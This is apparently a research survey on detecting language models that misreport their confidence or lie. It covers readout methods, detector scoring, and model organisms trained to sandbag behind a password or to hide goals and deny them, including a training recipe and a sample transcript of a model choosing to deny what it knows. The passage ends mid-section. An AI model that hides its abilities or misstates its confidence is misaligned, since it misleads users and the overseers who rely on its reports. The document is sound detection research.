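# Detecting Deliberately Misreported Confidence in Language Models Told or Trained to Lie

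## What it means to misreport confidence on purpose

Most language models will say how confident they are in an answer if asked, as a percentage or in words such as "almost certain". This stated confidence can be wrong for innocent reasons, but it is deliberately misreported when it departs from what the model's own computation supports because someone told the model to exaggerate or because training rewarded exaggeration. Researchers study whether an outside observer can detect this. They usually tell or train a model to misreport its confidence, then compare its output with evidence from inside the model or from a fresh conversation.

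*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question of who directed the film *Fight Club* to explain how researchers measure confidence. Suppose a model's internal signals assign a 60% probability to the correct answer, David Fincher. Told to be candid, the model answers "David Fincher, about 60% sure". Told to sound authoritative, it answers "David Fincher, 95% sure". Told to hide what it knows, it answers "I have no idea". Assuming the instructions don't change the internal signals, which experiments have to check, only the candid reply matches them.

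### Gaps, miscalibration and misreports

A model's stated confidence is the certainty it expresses in its output. Its internal confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct according to the model's own computation, and researchers take this estimate from the model's probabilities or from the numbers passing through its network. The confidence gap is stated confidence minus internal confidence for the same answer. It is zero for the candid reply and plus 35 points for the authoritative one. "I have no idea" contains no figure and no answer to attach one to, so a researcher first has to get the model's best guess by other means.

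A gap between a model's internal confidence and its stated certainty does not show what caused it. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, an early study comparing the two, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 multiple-choice questions without telling it to misreport anything. Asked where one would worry about finding a cavity, it chose "teeth" with an internal confidence of 0.69 and a stated certainty of 1.00. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", it chose "school" with 0.99 internally and 0.20 stated. No model could know the answer to the kindergarten question, so the low stated figure looks more sensible than the internal one, which is also only a proxy for the model's confidence.

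Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and measuring it requires many answers and an answer key. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, use "calibration" only for comparisons with correctness and use other terms for disagreement between two confidence signals. This distinction is worth keeping because calibration doesn't show whether a model reports its internal estimate faithfully. A model that outputs 60% whenever its internal estimate is 60% reports faithfully even if only a third of those answers are right. A model told to add 30 points to every figure could be well calibrated by luck if its internal estimates were 30 points too low.

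A deliberate misreport is a stated confidence that differs from the model's own estimate because of an instruction, an incentive or a trained policy. To establish one, a researcher must show what the model's estimate was, that the stated confidence differs from it, and what caused the difference. The answer itself can be true, as in the *Fight Club* example, where the 95% is a misreport even though Fincher did direct the film. The philosopher Neri Marsili makes the same point about people in *Lying and Insincerity*, arguing that sincerity depends on whether a statement matches what the speaker thinks, regardless of whether it is true.

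Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* proposes that a speaker lies only when more confident that a statement is false than that it is true. A politician who thinks a claim is 75% likely to be true and asserts it without qualification is inaccurate, and perhaps misleading, but not lying. By that standard, the model that is 60% confident that Fincher directed the film does not lie when it names him. But "I am 95% sure" is, on its face, a statement about the model's own confidence, and Marsili applies the test directly to such statements. On this reading, the model lies about how confident it is.

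A model can misreport its confidence on purpose only if it has an estimate to depart from. Keeling and Street think models plausibly have degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive and add that the usual measuring techniques might fail to track such beliefs even if they exist. Two later studies strengthen the case that models have them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, some probabilities and some decisions, such as whether to take a bet. They then inferred one number per case from part of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out outputs correctly roughly 80 to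 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) subtracted the internal states of Google's Gemma 3 27B on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence questions, then added the difference to the model's internal states while it worked on new questions. The model then declined fewer questions, and it declined more when they subtracted the difference instead. They used the model's probability of declining to sort questions by confidence, so the difference does not cleanly isolate confidence. Their follow-up analysis attributed the effect mainly to confidence shifting between the answers and the option to decline, and less to a change in the decision rule. Neither study involved asking a model to misreport its confidence. Together they make it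 reasonable to speak of a capable model's own confidence estimate, but they leave open whether that estimate stays readable once the model has a reason to conceal it.

### A false answer given with high confidence

Now suppose the model answers "Quentin Tarantino, 95% sure". Its internal confidence in Fincher may still be 60%, but the stated 95% is about Tarantino. It should therefore be compared with the model's internal confidence in Tarantino, which might be 5%.

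When the answer stays fixed, a researcher tests for a misreport by comparing two numbers for that answer and explaining the difference. Testing whether a false answer is a lie instead requires independent evidence that the model believes the answer is false, which is called belief verification. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They note that an experiment can easily miss this condition, because a model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the reply as a reflex with no sense of asserting a falsehood. For their trivia experiments, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took the correct answer as evidence of belief. They acknowledge that this evidence is imperfect,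 since a prompt that gives the model a role may lead it to adopt the false belief while playing that role.

A false answer and an inflated confidence figure can also occur separately. "Quentin Tarantino, 5% sure" is a false answer with an honest confidence figure. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave roughly this kind of reply when told to answer falsely and then asked how likely the answer was to be true. A detector of factual lies should flag that reply, but a detector of inflated confidence should not.

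### Readouts and how to score them

A readout is any procedure that estimates a model's internal confidence or whether it is lying. The one that needs the least computation uses token probability. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and at each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the probability of "David" is some indication of how strongly the model favours Fincher. But token probability measures which text is likely to follow, so ordering the model to name Tarantino makes "Quentin" a very likely token without making the model any surer that Tarantino directed the film.

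P(True) is a more direct measure of confidence. The researcher shows the model a finished answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of "True". This works in a fresh context, without the original instruction to deceive. Researchers can also ask the question many times and count how often each answer appears. In Keeling and Street's illustration, 95 replies of "David Fincher" out of 100 suggest a confidence of about 95%, while 40 for Fincher, 35 for Sofia Coppola and 25 for Tarantino suggest about 40%. For free-form answers, which can word the same reply in many ways, Zhang and colleagues first group the samples by meaning, then measure how widely the meanings vary, which is called semantic entropy.

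Other readouts use the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between prompt and output. A probe is a small classifier trained on examples that researchers have labelled, so that it can read some property from the activations, such as whether the model is lying. It learns whatever separates the labelled examples, so it may detect something that accompanied lying in those examples rather than lying itself.

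A detector built on any of these gives each answer a suspicion score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Kumaran and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and they note that rescaling a model's confidence to improve calibration does not change AUROC.

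Anyone using a detector has to pick a threshold and act on it. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers flagged at that threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed. Suppose that 10 answers in 1,000 are lies. A detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as random guessing. A detector that catches nine of the ten lies and wrongly flags a tenth of the honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 90%, but it raises 99 false alarms. A detector that scores well on a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest answers can therefore still be unusable where lies are rare.

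To score a detector, researchers need models they know to be dishonest. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that others can test detection methods on it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built model organisms to imitate sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability or understating that ability. Their models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise the score by at least ten percentage points, which showed that the model still had the ability.

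Without a password, hidden ability can look exactly like ignorance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes up an idea from clinical neuropsychology, where examiners have long had to recognise patients who feign impairment. Someone who knows nothing scores about 25% on four-option questions, so someone who scores 5% over a long test must know the right answers and be avoiding them. The method fails if the test-taker aims for 25%.

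### Belief and commitment

The question "How confident are you?" can mean either how likely a claim is to be true or how firmly the speaker would stand behind it if challenged. A sincere speaker's answers to the two usually agree. But a debater assigned the weaker side may defend it throughout the debate while privately thinking it false.

Words like "certainly" and "perhaps" convey both how strongly a speaker believes a claim and how strongly they commit to its truth. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili imagines a speaker who thinks a claim is 75% likely. "Certainly" overstates that belief by 25 points and "perhaps", read as 50%, understates it by 25, yet "certainly" seems more insincere. Marsili explains this by saying that a speaker who uses "certainly" commits more strongly to the claim's truth, and that breaking a stronger commitment is more serious. The argument rests on intuitions about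 examples, but it raises a real problem for anyone who collects a single confidence score from a model, because one score can't show belief and commitment separately.

Asad and colleagues address this by asking the model two questions after each answer. One asks for its "confidence in defending this answer if challenged", judged by how coherent and persuasive the reasoning is. The other asks for the probability that the answer is factually correct, regardless of how persuasive it is. The model picks one of ten categories for each, from "barely defensible" to "fully committed defense" for the first and from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct" for the second. The first rating is its commitment and the second is its reported belief. Both are self-reports, and Asad and colleagues note that they establish neither an internal belief nor how the model would behave if actually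 challenged. The confidence gap needs an internal readout on one side, so the difference between these two ratings does not measure it.

This ambiguity could explain some gaps between a model's internal and stated confidence without any intent to deceive. A model with 60% internal confidence in the answer "Fincher" that outputs "95% confident" may be reporting how well it could argue for that answer. We can call the figure a misreport only if the question made clear which kind of confidence to report.

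### When nobody can check the answer

Where an answer key exists, a reader can ignore the stated confidence and look the answer up. Often there is no key, or checking takes more effort than the answer is worth, so readers use the stated confidence to decide whether to look further. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes self-report as the first signal people use to verify an output, investigating doubtful answers and trusting confident ones. In the same paper, four families of models reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with no mention of any instruction to misreport. A misreport can also do damage without convincing anyone of a falsehood. Marsili describes a thief who gives a lottery winner a wrong address for claiming the prize, wanting only to make the winner unsure enough to leave the house and check.

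Evaluators can correct for ordinary miscalibration by measuring how far a model's accuracy falls below 90% when it claims 90% confidence on questions with known answers, then discounting its other figures accordingly. This works only if the model reports confidence the same way on questions nobody can check, and a model may not do so if it has an incentive to misreport or learned to in training. Understatement is also a risk, because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that hides its abilities could go into use with too few safeguards.

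Three kinds of experiments bear on the problem. In experiments on confidence reports, a model states a figure or a phrase, and researchers compare it with a readout for the same answer. A larger body of work studies factual lies, where a model asserts something false and a detector has to distinguish it from an honest assertion. The rest studies hidden abilities, where a model fails at tasks it could do or denies being able to do them. A probe that catches the false "Tarantino" may well miss an inflated 95% for Fincher, because Fincher is the model's top answer and only the number is misreported.

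## Creating test cases in which the model's real confidence is known

Researchers score a detector by comparing its output with labels. If they label an answer a lie when the model believed it, a detector that correctly rates the answer honest is marked wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack enough examples they can label reliably, and that this shortage holds back work on deception more than anything else.

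If researchers fine-tune a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, the model may be lying. But like the model trained to claim that the sky is green, it may instead have learned a reflex or a false belief. Alice gets the same wrong answers in all three cases. Smith and colleagues compare the reflex to a dog that whines at the door when it wants to play in the garden. The owner wrongly thinks it needs the toilet, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door.

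Asad and colleagues ran into this problem with models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly when a message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. Two of these models, built on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-72B, rated how likely their false answers were to be true, and the ratings averaged 0.844 and 0.866. Asad and colleagues conclude that the models behave as though they believe the false answers they were trained to give. A model could lie in its ratings too, so the ratings don't prove belief. Still, anyone who tested a lie detector on these two models without checking what they believe would count every unflagged false answer as a miss, even though the model may have believed it.

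To label a statement a factual lie, a researcher needs to know only that the model thinks it is false, but labeling "95% sure" an overstatement requires knowing roughly how confident the model really is. The figure is badly inflated if the model's real confidence is 60% and about right if it is 93%. Most methods for establishing what a model believes come from work on factual lies and hidden goals, so researchers need to assess separately how useful they are for measuring degrees of confidence.

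### Ways to establish what a model believes

The simplest method is to remove the reason to lie and ask again. Cooney and colleagues did this in their trivia experiments and checked the replies against an answer key. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did not check replies against a key in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same letter ten times out of ten. They then added a note saying that the answer key marked a different letter, and collected responses that switched to that letter without mentioning the key.

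Answer keys can be wrong, and these errors are more common in cases labelled as lies than in those labelled honest. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check an earlier test set, in which Llama 3.3 70B answered hazardous-science questions under pressure. The checker disagreed with the keyed answer in 13% of the cases labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

Ten matching answers are a poor measure of a model's confidence. A model that chooses C only 75% of the time will still produce ten Cs in a row about once in 18 attempts. The filter also discards most questions on which the model is unsure. The remaining questions are good for testing factual lies, or for catching a model that claims not to know something it knows, but almost none of them can test whether a model has inflated 60% to 95%.

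A researcher can instead ask the model for its confidence directly. Kumaran and colleagues show the model a question, the answer options and its own earlier answer. The model then picks one of ten categories for how likely that answer is to be correct, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). This keeps the answer fixed, which a confidence test needs. But the confidence a model states without pressure may not be its real estimate. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right.

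Herrmann and Levinstein (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. A model can answer questions about its beliefs without inspecting anything internal, because it only has to produce the kind of reply its training favours. Researchers can therefore use repeated neutral ratings to establish how a model reports its confidence without pressure and to show that an instruction changed the report, but not to show that the original report matched the model's internal confidence.

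Asking under a neutral prompt also assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they instead gave it prompts that set up dramatic fictional scenes and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. They think the Qwen prompt changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

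Confidence is especially prone to this problem because almost any information can change it. A prompt that describes a question as easy gives the model a reason to be more confident. The note about the answer key is also evidence, and a model might reasonably change its belief after reading it. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this by asking instead whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. "Yes" is then false even if the key persuaded the model.

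Researchers can also put the evidence in the context, for example in a database search result that the model goes on to contradict. They can then label the response from the transcript alone and reuse the case with any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 honest and dishonest transcripts whose labels follow from the text or from common knowledge. Using another model as the judge, they estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

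A test case for confidence could tell the model that a laboratory test gave the right result on 70 of its last 100 samples, then ask how reliable the next result is. This gives a number to compare with the model's answer, but the model may not take the context seriously. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent with a security incident to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a piece of fiction that described its own rigid posture. A false line written for a fictional character isn't a lie to the reader. A practical drawback is that anyone who can read the prompt can spot the misreport without looking inside the model.

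Researchers can also tell a model its own probability of success, as in *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of agents that report their confidence to a user who decides whether to delegate. The experimenter can set the figure anywhere on the scale and knows it exactly, but the model may not accept it. A model told that it has a 40% chance on a question it finds easy has some reason to report a higher figure. A readout that works in this setting may also only be recovering a number from the prompt, so it may not work on an estimate the model formed itself.

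Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace can expose a lie. Smith and colleagues accept that an explicit statement of intent to deceive is generally enough to label a response deceptive. A trace containing "probably Fincher, but I should sound certain" would show that a stated confidence of 95% is too high, but not by how much. Traces also don't always reflect the computation that produced the answer. If every lie in a test set comes with a written admission, the test can't show whether a detector would catch a lie that has no such admission.

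A belief that the model really holds should also affect its behavior on tasks where it isn't asked about that belief. For a graded estimate, the natural tasks are decisions. If a model accepts a bet that needs a 50% chance of winning to break even but refuses one that needs 80%, its estimate seems to lie somewhere in between. Smolin and Wilder were able to predict some of a model's decisions and probabilities from others, which suggests that this can work for highly capable models. But inferring a belief from a choice requires knowing what the chooser is trying to achieve. A cautious model might refuse the second bet even if it put the chance of winning above 80%. Smith and colleagues note that biologists can usually assume an animal wants food or safety, while nobody is sure what drives, if any, to attribute to a language model.

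A probe's output can't serve as the known confidence against which to score a readout, although using it would avoid these complications. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that the output is not the model's own degree of belief. Training penalises the probe for reporting probabilities that don't fit the labels, but nothing penalised the underlying model in that way. An output of 0.6 is therefore the probe's best translation of the activations into a probability, given its training examples. It may still be useful as a readout of the model's confidence.

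### Three criteria for belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues turn some of these methods into a working definition. They avoid the word "deception", which implies intent, and look for knowing falsehoods. A transcript contains one if the model's final response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false in that context. They count a model as believing a statement if it meets any one of three criteria:

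1. Contextual evidence: the context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result.
2. Neutral elicitation: the context contains a pressure or incentive that should, given the model's training, lead it to deny the statement. After the smallest change that removes the pressure, the model asserts the statement with high probability, and no competing incentive remains.
3. Training-instilled belief: the model performs well on training data that it could fit only by internalising the statement. The developer may have supplied this data, or researchers may have added it later.

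Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood contextual when the model's contrary belief rests on contextual evidence, because a reader can identify the falsehood from the transcript alone. They call other knowing falsehoods introspective. An example is a model with a hidden goal saying "I have no hidden goal", since a model without one could honestly say the same words. Inflated confidence is usually introspective.

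The definition is practical, but it treats belief as yes-or-no. One could extend it by replacing the statement with "this answer has a 60% chance of being correct". Contextual evidence would then mean a stated frequency, and neutral elicitation would mean a figure that is stable across repeated questions. The training criterion is much harder to extend. If 60% of the training documents that name the director of *Fight Club* name David Fincher, a model fits them best by predicting his name 60% of the time. That 60% is an estimate of what documents contain, and the model could make it while almost certain who directed the film.

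The training criterion is also hard to satisfy for an ordinary belief. Researchers would have to show that the model could not have fitted the data without holding that belief, but a learned reflex would usually fit the data too.

### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For three families, the original researchers had checked only behaviour. One of these was the sandbagging models of Taylor and colleagues, who wrote that their models probably did not conceive of themselves as sandbagging. In three others, the designers had kept the secret or the test cues out of the training data, but the models might still have learned a pattern linking inputs to outputs. The best evidence of such beliefs came from the Gender Secret family, whose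 models tailor their answers to a supposed gender of the user while denying that they know it. These findings do not prove that the beliefs were absent, but they mean that a low detection score on these models could reflect either a weak detector or mislabelled lies.

Asking the models directly would not have settled the question either, because many were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes gives false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified model about four hidden traits it had not been trained to have, and it admitted to each in response to 17.5 to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so in response to 0 to 2.5%.

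They therefore trained their own organisms on those two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each organism has one of seven hidden behaviours: treating the user as a woman, treating the user as a man, making deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, inventing citations on AI safety, promoting itself, steering users away from harming animals, or flattering researchers from the AI company Anthropic. All deny the behaviour when asked. Of the 14 organisms, two for each behaviour, one failed to lie consistently, which left 13. Their lies concern hidden goals, knowledge and abilities, and none involves a confidence figure.

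The method, prompt distillation, trains a model to behave as if it still had a prompt that the researchers have taken away:

1. The researchers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that describes the hidden behaviour and how to deny it. It also tells the model to acknowledge the behaviour in its reasoning.
2. Another model writes about 2,000 questions, some that should trigger the behaviour and some just outside its limits. The researchers mix in ordinary trivia to preserve normal performance.
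3. The base model answers all of these with the system prompt in place, and a third model makes small edits so that the responses fit the intended behaviour more consistently.
4. The researchers delete the system prompt and fine-tune the base model on the edited responses, including the reasoning.

In one transcript, the model is asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. It reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. When asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then replies that it has no information.

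To check that a model held a belief, Cooney and colleagues discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. The weakness of this check is that they had trained the models to write such reasoning. They therefore also tested six of the organisms, the four with a gender secret and the two maths sandbaggers, on new kinds of tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. The gender organisms showed the intended behaviour in 60% of cases on average when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. An earlier male version from other researchers showed it in 49%. The sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of held-out maths questions, including problems disguised as interview puzzles.

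Even a model that fully held the belief would not score 100%, since many of the tasks had acceptable answers that didn't draw on it. The gender results are more persuasive because a model can reveal its assumption through the grammar of a translation. The 94% comes from the reasoning trace, where the researchers had trained the model to mention sandbagging. For the other seven organisms, the published checks on belief rely mainly on the trace filter. All of this makes the 13 organisms better test cases than their predecessors, though Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are still probable rather than certain.

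### Proving the belief is already lie detection

To show that a model believes what it denies, a researcher has to uncover the belief despite the denial. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method exposes in at least one setting. It could never include a model that concealed a belief from every known method, although people most want a detector for that kind of model.

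This selection can also favour one detector over another. Cooney and colleagues picked their cases by reading reasoning traces, and the detector that reads traces did best. They attribute its advantage partly to the selection. They leave open whether making a lie detectable by one method also makes it easier to detect by others. If it does, even a probe that doesn't use the trace would detect these lies more easily than those of a model that writes no admissions.

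The maths sandbagger shows how the reasoning can be circular. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on the model's denials, the AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when an earlier turn in the conversation contained an example of the sandbagging. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked without such an example, and they note that a second tool for reading activations also did worst on this model. They may well be right, but the evidence that the denials were wrongly labelled as lies comes from detectors, and the labels were meant to test a detector. Without independent evidence of what the model believes, we can't tell a missed lie from an honest denial.

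A team that only wants a detector to help find misbehaving models can verify the misbehaviour without establishing what the model believes. Tests for deliberately misreported confidence must establish the model's own estimate, because a misreport is by definition a departure from it. Test designers can still keep the evidence they use for labelling separate from the detector's measurement. If the reference figure comes from asking the model in a fresh conversation, a detector that also asks in a fresh conversation will agree with it almost automatically.

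### A clean test for confidence

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model organism that comes close to the right structure, though it involves a hidden goal rather than misreported confidence. Its system prompt ends with a line that marks the user as an enterprise or a free customer. The model recommended Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips, on 158 of 159 relevant questions from enterprise users and never to free users. It denied having a hidden goal in all 92 enterprise interrogations and all 90 free ones. A password made it reveal the goal in 99 of 100 enterprise conversations and 1 of 100 free ones. The last line of the prompt therefore determines whether the same denial is false or true. Labeling the denials to free users as true assumes that the same network can hold a belief under one line and lack it under the other.

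A confidence test could work the same way. The researcher would choose questions on which the model's confidence varies widely, record its answers and keep them fixed. Repeated neutral ratings of each answer would supply a reference estimate, and choices between bets would supply a second one. Only questions on which the two roughly agree would enter the test. The model would then report its confidence in the same answer twice, once under an instruction to be candid and once under an instruction to exaggerate or understate. Pairing questions with different reference estimates gives four combinations:

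| Reference estimate | Model states 60% | Model states 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Honest | Overstated |
| 95% | Understated | Honest |

A detector that simply flags high figures gets half of these wrong, and so does one that flags uncertain questions.

The prompts also need controls. One control is an instruction to sound authoritative but give an accurate figure, which matches the tone of the dishonest instruction without asking for a misreport. Another is a prompt that adds real evidence for the answer, which should raise both the model's estimate and its stated figure. A good detector should not flag this case. The question should ask for the probability that the answer is correct, so that the model doesn't report how firmly it could defend the answer. To test trained misreporting, researchers could teach a model to inflate its figures only when the prompt contains a particular line,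 then use held-out bets to check that it still acts on the lower estimate.

Researchers would also have to check that the instruction did not change the model's estimate. Asad and colleagues showed models their own instructed false answers in a new conversation, without the instruction. On two of three benchmarks, the models' ratings of how likely those answers were to be true typically rose, though only to between 0.07 and 0.27. A shift of that size hardly matters for judging whether a model thinks an answer is false, but it could be as large as a modest exaggeration of confidence. If the two reference methods agree only to within 15 percentage points, the test can label a jump from 60% to 95% as a misreport, but not a step from 60% to 70%.

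## Reading internal confidence and comparing it with the stated figure

To catch a misreport, a researcher needs to estimate how confident the model is in an answer when it states a different figure. Researchers mostly use the five methods below. The first four provide evidence about the model's confidence, while the last estimates whether the model lied and so gives no confidence figure to compare with the stated one.

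| Readout | What the researcher needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | Probabilities of the generated tokens | How predictable the text was |
| Semantic entropy | Many samples of the answer, and a way to group them by meaning | How widely the answers vary |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the next token | Probability that a given answer is correct |
| Correctness probe | Activations and an answer key | Probability that an answer is correct |
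| Follow-up probe | Activations and labelled lies | A score for lying |

### Readouts from the model's output

To get the mean token probability for a response of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token as it wrote it, Asad and colleagues take the ordinary average:

mean token probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which a single doubtful word lowers more than it lowers the ordinary average. For tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. The choice of tokens to average also matters. Asad and colleagues include the whole response, including its reasoning and confidence ratings, so a long stretch of predictable prose can hide doubt about one name.

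With either version, text can become more predictable for reasons unrelated to truth. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, then asked it to answer each one again. No wrong answer became right and five right answers became wrong, yet the geometric mean rose by 0.14 on average. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that on competition mathematics, the token probabilities of three small models differed from their actual accuracy by 68 to 75 percentage points on average.

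Token probability works much better when the answer is a single option number. In their study of when models decline to answer, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o four-option questions and divided the raw scores behind its probabilities by 4.1, a value they had chosen on separate questions to match confidence to accuracy. The average gap between the two was then under five points.

For semantic entropy, the researcher groups repeated samples by meaning and computes

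semantic entropy = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + qₖ log qₖ)

where each q is the share of samples in one group. Take the earlier illustration in which a model names Fincher 40 times, Coppola 35 times and Tarantino 25 times. With natural logarithms the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. If the model named Fincher 95 times and Tarantino five times, it would be 0.20. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it costs one generation per sample, plus a second model to judge which samples mean the same thing.

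Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question as a whole, so to compute a confidence gap for "Fincher", a researcher would instead use Fincher's share of the samples, 0.40. The samples have to come from a neutral prompt. A model told to name Tarantino will name him every time, so the entropy will be close to zero however uncertain the model is.

For P(True), Asad and colleagues use a new conversation that contains only the question and the finished answer, without the reasoning or any earlier confidence rating. They read the probabilities of the next token without letting the model write anything. T is the total probability of tokens that begin "True" or "Yes", in several spellings, and F is the total for "False" or "No":

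P(True) = T / (T + F)

If T is 0.30 and F is 0.20, P(True) is 0.60, and the half of the probability that went to other words drops out.

Their results also show why the new conversation is needed, because the order to answer falsely lowered the model's ratings even for replies that were not deceptive. Qwen3-32B wrote some replies of this kind under that order, for example when it refused or said openly that the answer was wrong. Its average ratings of how likely these replies were to be true ranged from 0.06 to 0.57 in the original conversation and from 0.47 to 0.94 in a new one.

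P(True) doesn't work on every model. On instructed lies about ethically charged choices, Qwen3-32B gave its answers a P(True) of 0.02 or less, in line with its written ratings. GLM-4.7-Flash gave its deceptive answers an average P(True) of 0.57 to 0.89, while its written ratings of the same answers were 0.17 to 0.56, and Asad and colleagues treat its P(True) as unreliable. They got no usable value from GPT-OSS-20B because it put so little probability on any of the expected words. These tests covered only deceptive answers, not honest answers with inflated figures. The answer's text also stays visible in the new conversation, so a model could give a clumsy lie a low rating because of its wording.

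### Probes trained on correctness

To build a correctness probe, researchers record the activations at one layer and position for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weight for each activation. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

probability correct = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained such probes on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and the probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. A simpler rule did about as well. It averages the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then checks which average a new answer is closer to. On the small model GPT-2, the rule reached 90% of its full-data score with 25 labelled examples.

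A probe trained on one set of questions often fails on another. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the probes' average AUROC on three other sets was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several sets at once raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters. On a further set, the TruthfulQA probes scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. New probes trained on that set reached 0.99, so it had a readable signal, but in a different direction from the one in TruthfulQA.

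A more basic problem in studying misreports is that whether an answer is correct differs from how confident the model is in it. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues found that P(True) and semantic entropy did little better than chance on most of the four models they compared, while probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. They explain that a model asserts these misconceptions confidently, so measures based on its output reflect what it believes rather than whether it is right. That is a failure in a hallucination detector, but a lie detector needs to measure what the model believes. Suppose a model sincerely answers "Sydney, 95% sure" when asked for the capital of Australia. If a correctness probe gives Sydney 5%, the 90-point gap looks like a serious misreport, even though the model accurately stated its confidence in a wrong answer.

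The probe may have found information that the model represents but doesn't use, and there is some evidence for this. When Cho and colleagues shifted Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction, its error rate on TruthfulQA went from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore has some influence on what the model writes, but this doesn't show that the probe's output is the model's own estimate. On questions where P(True) and a correctness probe disagree sharply, a researcher should not treat a gap between the stated confidence and the probe's output as evidence of a misreport.

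Miao and Ungar had each model answer every question 50 times and trained their probe to predict the share of correct answers. This target is closer to a degree of confidence than a right-or-wrong label is. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with that share at 0.80. But they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. The probe therefore estimates how likely the model is to get the question right, whereas a confidence gap concerns one particular answer.

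A correctness probe's scores can also drift during a conversation. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, froze its weights and applied it again after a user had replied. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score for that answer rose by about 0.32, even on questions left out of its training. The rise was smaller on Llama-3-8B, and Tran did not reliably find one on four other models. When the user instead pushed Qwen2.5-7B toward a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while that of P(True) stayed at about 0.86. For that model, the probe's score now followed whichever answer the model was sticking to. A model told to sound certain might also stick to its answer.

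### Readouts of lying

A follow-up probe takes its reading after the suspect statement. Cooney and colleagues built one, which they call Did-You-Lie, as follows:

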